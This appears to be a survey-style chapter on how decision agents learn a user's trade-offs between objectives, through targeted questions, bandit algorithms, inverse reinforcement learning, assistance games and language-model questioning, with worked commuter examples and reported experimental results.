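The method of Chajewska and colleagues values each question as if it were the last. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example where this goes wrong. Six outcomes form a circle, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, but the agent doesn't know which two. Those two have a utility of about 0.95 and the other four about 0.05. Each neighbouring pair has a decision that produces one or the other with equal probability. The agent can also choose a safe seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

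Without asking, the agent should choose the safe outcome, which has a utility of 0.75, since guessing a pair has an expected utility of only about 0.35. Now suppose it asks about outcome 2 and learns that the user likes it. The other outcome the user likes must be 1 or 3. Guessing between them yields 0.95 if right and 0.5 if wrong, or about 0.725 on average, which is still less than 0.75. A negative answer helps even less because it leaves four possible pairs. No single answer can change the decision, so each question on its own has zero value and the agent never asks. Yet two or three questions would identify the pair and raise the utility from 0.75 to 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, asking them would reduce utility by at most 0.06.

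An inconsistent commuter creates the same problem. If s is 100, no single answer can make the agent give up the taxi, although a long series of answers could.

Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a problem in which an agent acts step by step without seeing the true state, which here is the user's utility function. At each step the agent either asks a question or makes its decision and stops. Leaving out discounting, the value of having a probability distribution P over utility functions is

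V(P) = the larger of: the best expected utility from deciding now, and the best expected V after a question, minus that question's cost.

Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the value of the first question includes what the agent can gain from later ones. Computing V for every possible distribution is difficult. Even with only four outcomes, Boutilier's program needed more than three hours of preparation on a computer of the time. It could then choose each question almost instantly, but it often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions because its approximation of V was crude.

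Boutilier also warns that averaging utility over different possible users requires a common scale. In the commuting example, dividing every utility by w converts it into money, and a perfect answer is then worth about 3.8 per trip instead of 3.2. The change of scale can also reverse a decision. In the previous section, one noisy answer in favour of the train made the agent switch to it. In money terms, the same probabilities favour the taxi, because a commuter with w = 0.1 would pay 9 to save a minute and therefore has much more weight in the average. A practical advantage of money is that the designer can price the user's time in the same units.

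### Deciding without a prior

Both methods need a prior distribution over utility functions. If the agent has no earlier users to learn one from, it can use minimax regret instead. For each option, it finds the largest possible loss compared with the best option, under any utility function that fits the answers so far. It then picks the option whose largest loss is smallest. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, the largest loss is 15 for the taxi and 20 for the train, so the agent takes the taxi.

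Suppose the agent then asks whether the commuter would pay 10 to save 20 minutes. The commuter will say yes if w is below 2/3, and choosing the taxi can then lose at most 3.3. If the commuter says no, the train is certainly better. An agent that tolerates a loss of 5 can therefore stop after either answer. Wang and Boutilier compared several procedures that choose standard gambles to reduce the worst loss with as few questions as possible.

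This approach gives a worst-case guarantee, which an average cannot, and it would have flagged the patient who stood to lose 0.28. But it ignores how likely the worst case is, so the agent may use questions to rule out a w that hardly anyone has. Like any method that treats answers as certain, it can also be misled by a single mistaken answer.

### Asking when two guesses disagree

So far the agent has known what each option yields. In a multi-objective bandit, it has to learn this too, while its choices already affect the user. The measure of success is again user regret, summed over T pulls. If total regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per pull tends to zero. User regret doesn't account for the questions the agent asks, so researchers have to report the number of questions separately.

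Most of the methods build on Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing arms. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward. Before each pull, it draws one value for each arm from these distributions and pulls the arm with the best value. Arms it knows little about sometimes get a high value, so it still tries them. As the distributions narrow, it settles on the best arm.

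Durand and Gagné (2017), in *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization*, study the simplest way to involve the user. Before every pull, the agent draws a reward vector for each arm and the user picks a favourite. Durand and Gagné prove that for several common kinds of utility function, regret grows roughly with the square root of T, so four times as many pulls cause about twice the regret. But the constants in the bound are enormous (one is e²⁴, or about 26 billion, for two objectives), so it is little use for estimating regret over the first few thousand pulls.

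They also work out how accurate the estimates must be for the user to pick the right arm. For a commuter with w = 0.3, the taxi is better by 9.5, and the choice stays right as long as every estimated cost and time is within 4.75 of its true value. At w = 0.55, the taxi is better by only 0.75, and the errors must stay below 0.375. For the commuter with two hard limits, overestimating the shuttle's cost by slightly more than 1 would make it look too expensive.

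Few users would want to answer a question before every trip. Interactive Thompson Sampling (ITS), proposed in 2017 for linear utility, asks only when its two guesses about the best arm differ. It makes each guess by drawing a set of average rewards and a set of weights, then finding the best arm under them. When the guesses differ, it asks the user to compare the two arms' reward vectors. It then pulls the first arm, whether or not it asked. According to Roijers and colleagues, ITS needs about as many pulls as ordinary Thompson sampling does with a single objective.

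Their own method, Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS), extends the idea to utility functions of any shape. Before each pull, the agent goes through these steps:

1. Draw one plausible average reward vector for each arm.
2. Remove the arms whose vectors are dominated.
3. Draw two plausible utility functions from the Gaussian process fitted to the user's answers.
4. Find the best remaining arm under each utility function.
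5. If the two arms differ, and a statistical test on their past rewards shows a significant difference, ask the user to compare the two drawn vectors.
6. Pull the first arm and record its reward.

Step 5 uses Hotelling's T² test, which extends the t-test to vectors, with a threshold of 1%. The test keeps the agent from asking questions in the early rounds, when it has so little data on the arms that the vectors it would show are mostly guesses.

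*Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function* (Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2018) described an earlier version that drew two sets of rewards, as ITS does. The two guesses can then disagree because of uncertainty about the arms, which the user can't resolve. Drawing a single set ensures that any disagreement comes from uncertainty about the user, and in the later experiments this change reduced the number of questions without affecting regret.

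Disagreement is a good trigger because it occurs only when the agent's uncertainty could change its choice. Suppose the agent is sure that the commuter's w lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The train is better for any w in that range, so both guesses lead to the same choice and the agent doesn't ask. If the probability that the taxi is better is p, the guesses disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0.49 for a w spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 0.1 once the agent is 95% sure which option is better. The agent therefore asks less often as it becomes more certain, without anyone setting a schedule. The trigger also works in Boutilier's example, where two random guesses about the user's favourite pair would differ five times out of six.

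However, disagreement doesn't measure how much the choice matters. For a commuter with w = 0.58, the train is better by only 0.3 per trip. The agent will have trouble determining which side of 4/7 this commuter is on, and may keep asking long after the answers have stopped being worth the interruption. Adding a check on the value of information would solve this, but it would require more computation and an estimate of how much each question burdens the user.

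### How GUTS performed

Roijers and colleagues compared GUTS with a version of Thompson sampling that was given the user's true utility function from the start. The difference in performance shows how much the agent loses by having to learn about the user.

The first test had five arms and two objectives. The user's utility was proportional to the product of the two rewards, so the best arm was the balanced one, (0.4, 0.4), rather than a lopsided one such as (0.9, 0.1). Like the shuttle in the commuting example, the balanced arm is not the best under any weighted sum. ITS therefore kept losing utility at a steady rate, while the regret of GUTS levelled off close to that of the agent that knew the true function. GUTS also handled a problem based on organic farming, in which the agent had to encourage two species of pest-eating insects and the user cared only about the scarcer one.

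The researchers then generated 30 random problems with 20 arms, two objectives and cubic utility functions. After 1,500 pulls, GUTS had only 5.8% more regret than the agent that knew the utility function. To imitate a busy user, they also made GUTS wait for a number of pulls after each question. The results after 500 pulls were:

| Pulls to wait | Extra regret compared with knowing the utility function | Questions, as a share of those asked without waiting |
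|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 38.8% | 45.4% |

Waiting reduced the number of questions but also delayed the agent's learning. Roijers and colleagues suggest that each answer is more informative after a wait because the agent has learned more about the arms by then. Whether asking fewer questions is worth the extra regret depends on how burdensome each question is, which the experiment does not establish.

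GUTS did worse with four or six objectives, since a utility function with more inputs takes more answers to learn. Errors in the user's answers made little difference when they were about 2% or 10% of the best arm's utility. At 20%, regret sometimes rose suddenly after a run of wrong answers led the agent to rank a worse arm above a better one.

All the users in these tests were programs with fixed utility functions and random errors. The systematic preference reversals described in the previous section would be more harmful, because they could make both guesses agree on the wrong arm, and the agent would then stop asking. GUTS also has no proven regret bound. Roijers and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian process, which makes the method hard to analyse.

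### Planning the timing of questions

Sometimes only the final choice matters, as when a city tests traffic plans in a simulator, where a bad plan harms nobody. The agent then has a limited number of trials and questions, and its goal is to maximise the chance of finding the user's favourite option. Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) studied how the agent should divide its questions over time in *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification*.

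They first compared simple schedules on 10,000 random two-objective problems with linear utility. All but one of the agents in this table concentrated their pulls on the most promising arms:

| When the agent asks | How often it finds the best arm |
|---|---|
| At the end, after pulling every arm equally often | 67.0% |
| At the end | 67.8% |
| At the start | 72.7% |
| At regular intervals | 75.1% |
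| Never, because it knows the weights | 83.3% |

Asking at the end, which matches the usual procedure of planning first and letting the user choose afterwards, did barely better than pulling every arm equally often. Without information about the weights, the agent has to study every arm that might be best for some user. Asking at the start did better, even though the agent had to invent the options in its questions. Simulated users have no trouble with invented options, but people might, so asking early could help less in practice.

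Reymond and colleagues then let the agent plan when to ask, using Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning. The agent represents its beliefs about the user as probabilities over 100 evenly spaced sets of weights, called particles. If it assumes that 5% of answers are mistaken and the user picks the train, it multiplies the probability of every particle with w above 4/7 by 0.95 and that of every other particle by 0.05, then rescales the probabilities. Unlike the logistic model, this method assumes that mistakes are equally likely whether the options are close or far apart.

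To decide what to do next, the agent imagines many possible futures:

1. It draws plausible rewards for every arm and one particle, and pretends that these are the truth.
2. It tries a possible next step, which is either to pull one of the arms or to ask a question, and simulates the result.
3. It continues the simulation until it has used up both budgets, updating its imagined beliefs along the way.
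4. It scores the future by how confident it would be about the best arm at the end.

The agent takes the next step with the highest average score across many such futures, then repeats the process with its updated beliefs. This is close to Boutilier's idea of planning the entire conversation, but the agent plans as it goes instead of preparing for every possible distribution in advance.

On 30 new problems, the method found the best arm 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% for asking at regular intervals and 85.3% for an agent that knew the weights. It beat regular intervals on all 30 problems and closed a little over a third of the gap between them and the agent that knew the weights. However, it used 100,000 simulated futures, and the number needed grows quickly with the number of arms and objectives. A designer with many options to test may do better by asking at regular intervals, which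 needs no planning and already gives most of the improvement over asking at the end.

### When actions have lasting consequences

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit, an action can affect what the agent can do next. For example, a driver who joins the motorway can't turn off until the next exit. The user's preferences then apply to whole policies, and there may be far too many to compare in pairs. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the minimax regret approach to this setting to specify rewards only as precisely as a good policy requires.

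*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* guarantees a limit on the number of questions the agent asks. It assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect each of k objectives and that the user's utility is linear in those objectives. The user compares two policies and says which is better, or says they are indistinguishable if their utilities differ by at most ε.

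The agent first finds the best policy for each objective separately, then asks the user to compare these policies to choose a benchmark. Next, it computes more policies whose reward vectors point in different directions, without asking the user anything. Finally, it measures the value of each new policy relative to the benchmark by asking the user to compare the policy with a lottery. The lottery gives either the benchmark or doing nothing, which has a utility of zero, and the agent adjusts the probability until the user can't tell which option is better.

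Suppose the benchmark yields (10, 0) and another policy yields (4, 8). If the user finds the second policy as good as a 60% chance of the benchmark, then

0.6 × 10w = 4w + 8(1 − w), which gives w = 0.8.

With more objectives, the agent gets one such equation for each additional policy and solves them together. The number of comparisons grows logarithmically with 1/ε and only slightly faster than linearly with k. The agent can reuse the policies, so a new user only has to answer the comparisons.

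The guarantee on quality is weaker. The bound on lost utility is proportional to the cube root of ε, so a user who notices differences a thousand times smaller gets a bound only ten times tighter. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better method could improve this bound. The method also requires users to judge lotteries consistently, which is a strong assumption given the evidence on preference reversals.

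A policy that lists an action for every situation is hard for a person to judge, so the researchers show how to replace it with at most k + 1 trajectories, each with a probability. For example, a drive to the airport might take 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise. Their average rewards match the policy's exactly. But the spread of outcomes may differ, so the summary could mislead a user who cares about single outcomes, as under expected scalarised returns (ESR).

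### Learning from records instead of trials

A company may not want to test a new policy on its customers. *IMO3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the outcomes from records of an old policy and uses questions only to learn the designer's weights. If the old policy chose the train one day in five, the method can evaluate a new policy that always chooses it by counting each recorded train day five times. Actions the old policy rarely chose would get very large multipliers, which make the estimates unstable, so the method caps the multipliers.

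The agent computes the best policy for each of 500 random sets of weights. Each question shows the designer the estimated results of one of these policies and asks whether they are acceptable. The agent selects questions whose answers, taken together, should make its estimate of the designer's weights as precise as possible. After a fixed number of answers, it estimates the weights and recommends the policy that is best under those weights.

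The guarantee concerns simple regret, the utility lost by the final recommendation alone. One part of this bound shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. The other comes from errors in the estimated outcomes and shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as much data. Once this second part dominates, the agent gains almost nothing by asking more questions.

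Wang and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on a standard mathematical benchmark, car safety design, stock investment and news recommendation. It matched or beat the alternatives on all four. Versions that chose questions based on earlier answers did no better than the fixed selection. Reymond and colleagues did find a benefit from good timing, but their agent was still running trials and could use each answer to choose the next trial. In IMO3 the records are already complete, so an early answer cannot affect which data are collected.

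Calling a policy "acceptable" is also vaguer than comparing it with another. In the model, the designer judges every policy against the same unstated standard, such as the policy now in use. A real designer who has just seen an excellent result may reject one they would have accepted an hour earlier.

### When to ask again

All of these methods assume that the user's utility function stays the same. Reymond and colleagues intend their 5% error rate to allow for changes of preference as well as mistakes, but the agent still adapts slowly. Each clear answer multiplies the odds in favour of one side by 19, so after five answers for the train, the agent needs five for the taxi to return to where it began, even if the commuter got a new job overnight and now has to hurry.

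An agent that expects change can work out when its information is too old. In the previous section, the commuter's w had a 10% chance each day of being redrawn from five values. Suppose the commuter says, correctly, that the train is better today. Asking again the next day would be worth only about 0.6 for that day's trip, because w has probably not changed. After five days it would be worth 2.3, and after ten days 3.7. If a question is worth asking only when its value exceeds 2, the agent should ask again by the fifth day, or earlier if it counts the benefit to later trips. If the commuter had preferred the taxi, these values would be 0.3, 1.3 and 2.1. They are lower because the taxi is also the best guess when the agent knows nothing, so an outdated answer does less harm.

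The cost of 2 is the least certain number in this calculation. In Boutilier's examples it is a chosen value, between 0.01 and 0.08 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Chajewska and colleagues suggest assigning a higher cost to questions where the user is nearly indifferent, because these are the hardest to answer, and a lower cost to a second question in a row about the same outcome. The cost also depends on the moment. A commuter may be willing to compare journeys on a quiet evening but not while running for a train, and an agent negotiating for its user may have to answer the other side before the user can reply. At such times the agent has to rely on what it can learn without asking.

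## Learning trade-offs from behaviour and conversation

An agent can learn about its user without interrupting, by watching the user's choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and infers the reward function behind it. If the agent already knows the objectives, it only has to infer their weights.

### What a choice reveals

Suppose the commuter never makes mistakes and takes the train. The agent learns that w, the weight on cost, is at least 4/7. Every value from 4/7 to 1 is equally consistent with the choice, and a hundred more train rides at the same prices would not narrow this range. This is the identification problem of inverse reinforcement learning. It is worse when the objectives are unknown too, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

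Seeing the commuter choose in different circumstances narrows the range. If the taxi fare falls from 20 to 15 one morning and the commuter still takes the train, w must be at least 2/3. If the fare then falls to 12 and the commuter takes the taxi, w is at most 20/27, or about 0.74. An agent that only watches has to wait for such choices to arise, but one that also acts can create them, for example by finding a discounted taxi and letting the commuter decide whether to take it. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study an agent that chooses its behaviour partly to learn from a partner's response. They show that the agent can learn the reward function efficiently if its actions have enough influence on the situations that follow.

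Mistakes can also be informative. Under the logistic choice model with s = 10, a commuter with w = 0.7 takes the train on 61% of mornings and one with w = 0.9 on 76%, so the agent can tell them apart by how often they take it. If they made no mistakes, both would take the train every morning. But the agent has to know s to infer w this way, because a frequency of 61% also fits w = 0.64 with s = 5, or w = 0.83 with s = 20. Watching the commuter at two different fares would give the agent two equations, enough to solve for both w and s.

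That solution relies on the logistic model being right. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it, even if the agent favours simple explanations. The same train rides could come from a commuter who wants to save money or from one who wants to save time but always chooses badly.

An agent can also go wrong by assuming linear utility. Suppose it watches the commuter with two hard limits, who takes the shuttle every day. No weight makes the shuttle the best option, so the agent treats each ride as a mistake and looks for the weight that makes this mistake most likely. With s = 10, that weight is w = 0.59. The agent would then choose the train, which arrives too late for this commuter, and seeing more shuttle rides would make it more confident in this weight.

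### Inferring weights from demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of someone performing a task. Some earlier methods infer weights from demonstrations by guessing a set of weights, training an agent under them, comparing its behaviour with the demonstration, and repeating the process with a new guess. Training a new agent for every guess is slow. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, do the expensive work once, before they see the user's behaviour:

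1. They train a software agent to act well under any weights in a fine grid.
2. They run the agent under each set of weights and record the total reward vector it collects.
3. They train a neural network to predict the weights from the reward vector.

The network can then estimate a user's weights from a demonstration almost immediately, without asking the user anything. Since people don't always act optimally, the agent sometimes takes its second or third choice of action in half the training demonstrations.

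Lu and colleagues compared their method with two older ones in three simulated worlds. In the first, a submarine trades time against the value of ten treasures, and the method always found weights that led to the right treasure. It was 20% and 42% more accurate than the older methods. In the second, an agent collects items near a busy road and has five objectives, including speed, safety and obeying traffic rules. The gap between the rewards earned under the inferred weights and those earned under the true ones was at least 94% smaller than with either older method. In the third, which has six objectives and a second agent, this gap was about 75% smaller. Even including all the training, the method took 50% to 95% less time than the older ones.

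These tests favoured the new method because the demonstrations came from the same kind of agent that had produced the training data, with the same proportion of imperfect runs, and the researchers averaged 100 runs for each set of weights. A real user makes different mistakes and may provide only a few examples. Lu and colleagues leave human demonstrations and non-linear utility to future work.

They count an inference as correct if it leads to the same policy as the true weights, even if the numbers differ. This is sensible as long as the options stay the same. Trained on the commuting example, such a network would estimate w at about 0.79 whenever it saw the commuter take the train, because that is the average of all the weights that lead to that choice. This estimate is good enough for choosing between the taxi and the train. But suppose a coach starts running that costs 4 and takes 37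 minutes, which makes it better than the train if w is above 7/8. An agent using 0.79 would keep a commuter whose true weight is 0.9 on the train. An agent that remembered the whole range from 4/7 to 1 would do better, because it could tell that it should ask the commuter about the coach.

### Assistance games

The methods above assume that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this assumption rules out much of what people do when they teach. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee would point out where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does. The robot also shouldn't copy the person's goals as its own. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should make coffee for the person, not want coffee itself.

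They therefore model the problem as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ, and each player sees what the other does. For the commuter, θ could be w. The agent might book a taxi, ask a question, or wait to see what the commuter does. It compares these options by their expected effect on the commuter's utility, including the value of what it would learn for later trips, so it needs no separate rule for when to ask.

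The main theoretical result is that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP, the kind of problem that Boutilier used to plan questions. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and θ. The robot only has to keep track of the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the whole history. This makes the problem much easier than most problems in which two agents have to coordinate with incomplete information, though it is still hard. The result assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their policies in advance.

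Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that acting optimally is not always the best way to teach. In their example, a robot watches a person make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
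|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

A person working alone would do better to make two staples, but that choice would suggest to the robot a strong preference for staples. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 in value but shows the robot that the preference is weak, and gains 4.1 from what the robot then makes. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

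The researchers also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid in which some places were more rewarding than others, using 500 randomly generated reward functions. The robot did better afterwards when the simulated person had shown it several good areas than when the person had gone straight to the best one and stayed there.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to assistance games is that the robot can interpret behaviour only through a model of how people choose. In the grid experiment, the robot performed best when it assumed the person was moderately reliable. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the person could not show which one was right.

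Habit causes a more serious error. Suppose the commuter compares the options once, chooses the train, and then takes it for ten mornings without thinking. In the five-value example with s = 10, one decision in favour of the train raises the probability that w exceeds 4/7 from 0.40 to 0.61. An agent that mistakes the ten mornings for ten separate decisions raises it to 0.996. It then sees almost no value in asking, so it is unlikely to discover its mistake. The same happens if the commuter takes the train because an employer won't pay for taxis. Assistance games give an agent a reason to ask when it is uncertain, but they don't prevent this kind of unjustified certainty.

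Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested how much the choice of model of human behaviour matters. In their version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The researchers recorded five people building in 18 sessions and compared eight such models. Real builders had finished 42% of the house after five minutes. Models designed only to maximise reward had finished about 96% and predicted people's actions badly. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but had finished less than 20%, because their small errors accumulated. Models that combined imitation with planning came close to people on both measures, finishing 40% to 44% of the house, and produced the most helpful assistants.

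### Scaling up

Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, while the Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at the Minecraft game. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions before choosing one. With a simulated builder, the assistant completed about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper completed 3% and saved the builder about four actions.

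Real participants also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones. But the assistant could not ask questions, and it was learning a design for a house instead of a trade-off between objectives. The experiment shows that an agent can infer a complicated goal while acting, but it did not test how well an agent would combine this with asking questions.

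Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way, treating chat messages as actions and rewarding the model at the end for how well it did the user's true task. Developers now often train language models on people's ratings of single responses, which can discourage clarifying questions. The proposed reward would encourage a question whenever the answer improved the final result. But it would depend on a simulated user, so the objection about human models would apply again.

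Computing good policies remains difficult. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning over all possible beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. Its exact solution covers problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly. Its algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight, and it proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. These results concern one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that several people with different goals may have reasons to mislead the robot.

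### Questions in ordinary language

A user can often say in one sentence what would take many choices to reveal. If the commuter says "I'd pay 10 to save 20 minutes, but I wouldn't pay 15", the first part puts w below 2/3 and the second puts it above 4/7. A language model can translate the sentence into these two limits, and the agent can update its beliefs as it would after a comparison.

Most remarks are less exact. If the commuter says "money is a bit tight this month", the agent needs to estimate how likely someone with each possible weight would be to say that. Suppose a language model estimates that the likelihoods for w = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 7 : 8. If the five weights were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 15/22, or about 0.68, that w exceeds 4/7. This result is only as accurate as the model's estimates of what people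 would say. Language can also reveal requirements that no weight on cost and time can express, such as "I have to be there by nine" or "I need a seat so that I can work".

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to question people about their preferences and to interpret the answers. They recruited 388 participants for three tasks: recommending articles, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and specifying which email addresses a program should accept. GPT-4 questioned some participants for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, yes-or-no questions, or for judgements on examples it had invented. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

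Questioning users led to higher final accuracy than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and did better in seven of ten when the researchers also gave credit for learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three tasks, though the difference on the moral question could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 to 30 people. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing descriptions. Written descriptions can also be incomplete. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

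In this method, the agent's beliefs exist only as a transcript that the language model rereads before each prediction. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses explicit weights instead. For news recommendations, GPT-4 names ten features of articles, such as whether they discuss science, and ranks them by likely importance. A separate program keeps a probability distribution over the user's weights for these features. It chooses the comparison expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most (not necessarily the one with the highest value of information), and GPT-4 turns this into a readable question with two sample articles. After the user answers, the program updates the distribution with the logistic model.

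The researchers assigned about 40 people to each version of the system, gave them five minutes of questions, and tested the predictions on 15 pairs of real articles. The full system predicted people's choices most accurately. GPT-4 was less accurate than the program with explicit weights, even when given the same questions and answers. Replacing the program's comparisons with ones GPT-4 had chosen also made the predictions worse. Participants' own rankings of the features poorly predicted their choices, so asking people what matters most to them can't replace learning the weights.

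Later systems also have the language model decide when to stop asking questions. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), the model questions the user within a fixed limit on messages, stops once it judges that it has learned enough, and writes rules for later decisions. This is simple to build, but it relies on the model's impression instead of calculating how much another answer would help.

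### Whether language models ask about what matters

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models ask for information that would change their decisions. They gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff, and withheld several facts that a simulated operator could supply. For each missing fact, an optimisation program calculated the minimax regret of not knowing it. Many of the facts that mattered were paired with one that sounded equally important but made no difference to the best plan. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline mattered, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline did not.

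The table gives the results for each model's first plan. A loss of 0 means the plan is the best possible, and a loss of 1 usually means that nobody could carry it out.

| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Loss when the model had to ask | Loss with all the facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
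| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could usually make a good plan from complete information, so most of the loss came from what they failed to find out. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. On the larger tasks, this small preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions on each task in the main group of larger problems but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

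The test was stricter than an ordinary conversation because the operator refused to answer general questions such as "Are there any other constraints?" It was also more about missing facts than preferences, since only 9% of the hidden items changed what the plan should optimise. The weakness would still matter for preferences, because an agent that can't tell which vehicle's deadline affects the plan may also fail to see that the commuter's exact weight matters only near 4/7. An optimisation program can easily calculate this, which suggests letting such a program choose the question and the language model phrase it, much as Handa and colleagues do.

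*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes a test that is closer to preference elicitation. A language model plays a decision-maker, such as a school principal, with its own utility function, and reveals its preferences during the conversation, for example by setting targets or reacting to a proposed solution. The researchers can measure how well the final solution satisfies the decision-maker's utility function. But simulated users may be too helpful. Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The team therefore adjusted the simulated operator in their main test to behave more like the people.

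When a user rejects a plan without explaining why, the agent must again infer preferences from behaviour. If the commuter just says "no" to a taxi, the reason could be a high w, a dislike of taxis or a change of plan for the day. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats a user's follow-up messages to a chat assistant as behavioural evidence. It assumes that each message is, on average, an attempt to get a more satisfying response, and combines many messages to find what stays the same across conversations. One correction may reveal very little, but users make corrections anyway, so the agent can learn from them without asking extra questions.

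## Why separate users make the problem harder

Most of the methods described so far serve one user and treat everyone else as part of the environment. When other agents are also making choices, the result of an action for a user can depend on what those agents do. An agent then needs to know more than its own user's utility function, and in some cases even complete knowledge does not lead to a stable outcome.

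The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues sorts multi-agent problems with several objectives by their rewards and their utilities. With team rewards, every agent receives the same reward vector, while with individual rewards the vectors can differ. The agents may all share one utility function, or each may use its own user's. Under social choice, users keep their own utility functions, but a designer looks for the outcome that is best for the group by a standard such as fairness.

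| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team rewards | A company's delivery vans | Friends choosing a holiday together | A planner looking for a fair holiday for those friends |
| Individual rewards | None | Commuters who could share a taxi | A city setting road tolls for those commuters |

The friends all get the same hotel, price and hours of sunshine, but one may care most about the price and another about the museums nearby. One cell of the table is empty because people with the same utility function can still get different utilities if their reward vectors differ. Two commuters may both put a weight of 0.7 on cost, but if one takes a taxi alone and the other takes the train, their utilities are −17 and −12.5.

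Individual rewards also make it harder to rule out outcomes before learning users' preferences. Friends on the same holiday agree about which holidays are dominated, so their agents can discard these at the start. Commuters may disagree about which outcomes are dominated. Suppose one takes a taxi alone while the other takes the train. This outcome is dominated for the first commuter, because sharing the taxi would be cheaper and just as fast, but not for the second, because no outcome is cheaper than the train. Rădulescu notes that little work exists on individual rewards with unknown utility functions, and that researchers have yet to settle what should count as a solution.

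### One utility function for a whole team

If all the agents share one utility function, learning it is still the single-user problem. A delivery company can answer the same questions comparing cost and speed whether it runs one van or fifty, and its answers apply to every van. In principle, a designer could treat the whole fleet as a single agent that chooses every van's action.

The number of combinations makes the problem hard. If ten vans can each take one of three routes, there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) joint actions, and the coverage set can grow quickly as well. According to the survey, each agent directly affects only a few others, so planners can often keep such problems manageable by splitting the total reward into parts that each depend on a small group.

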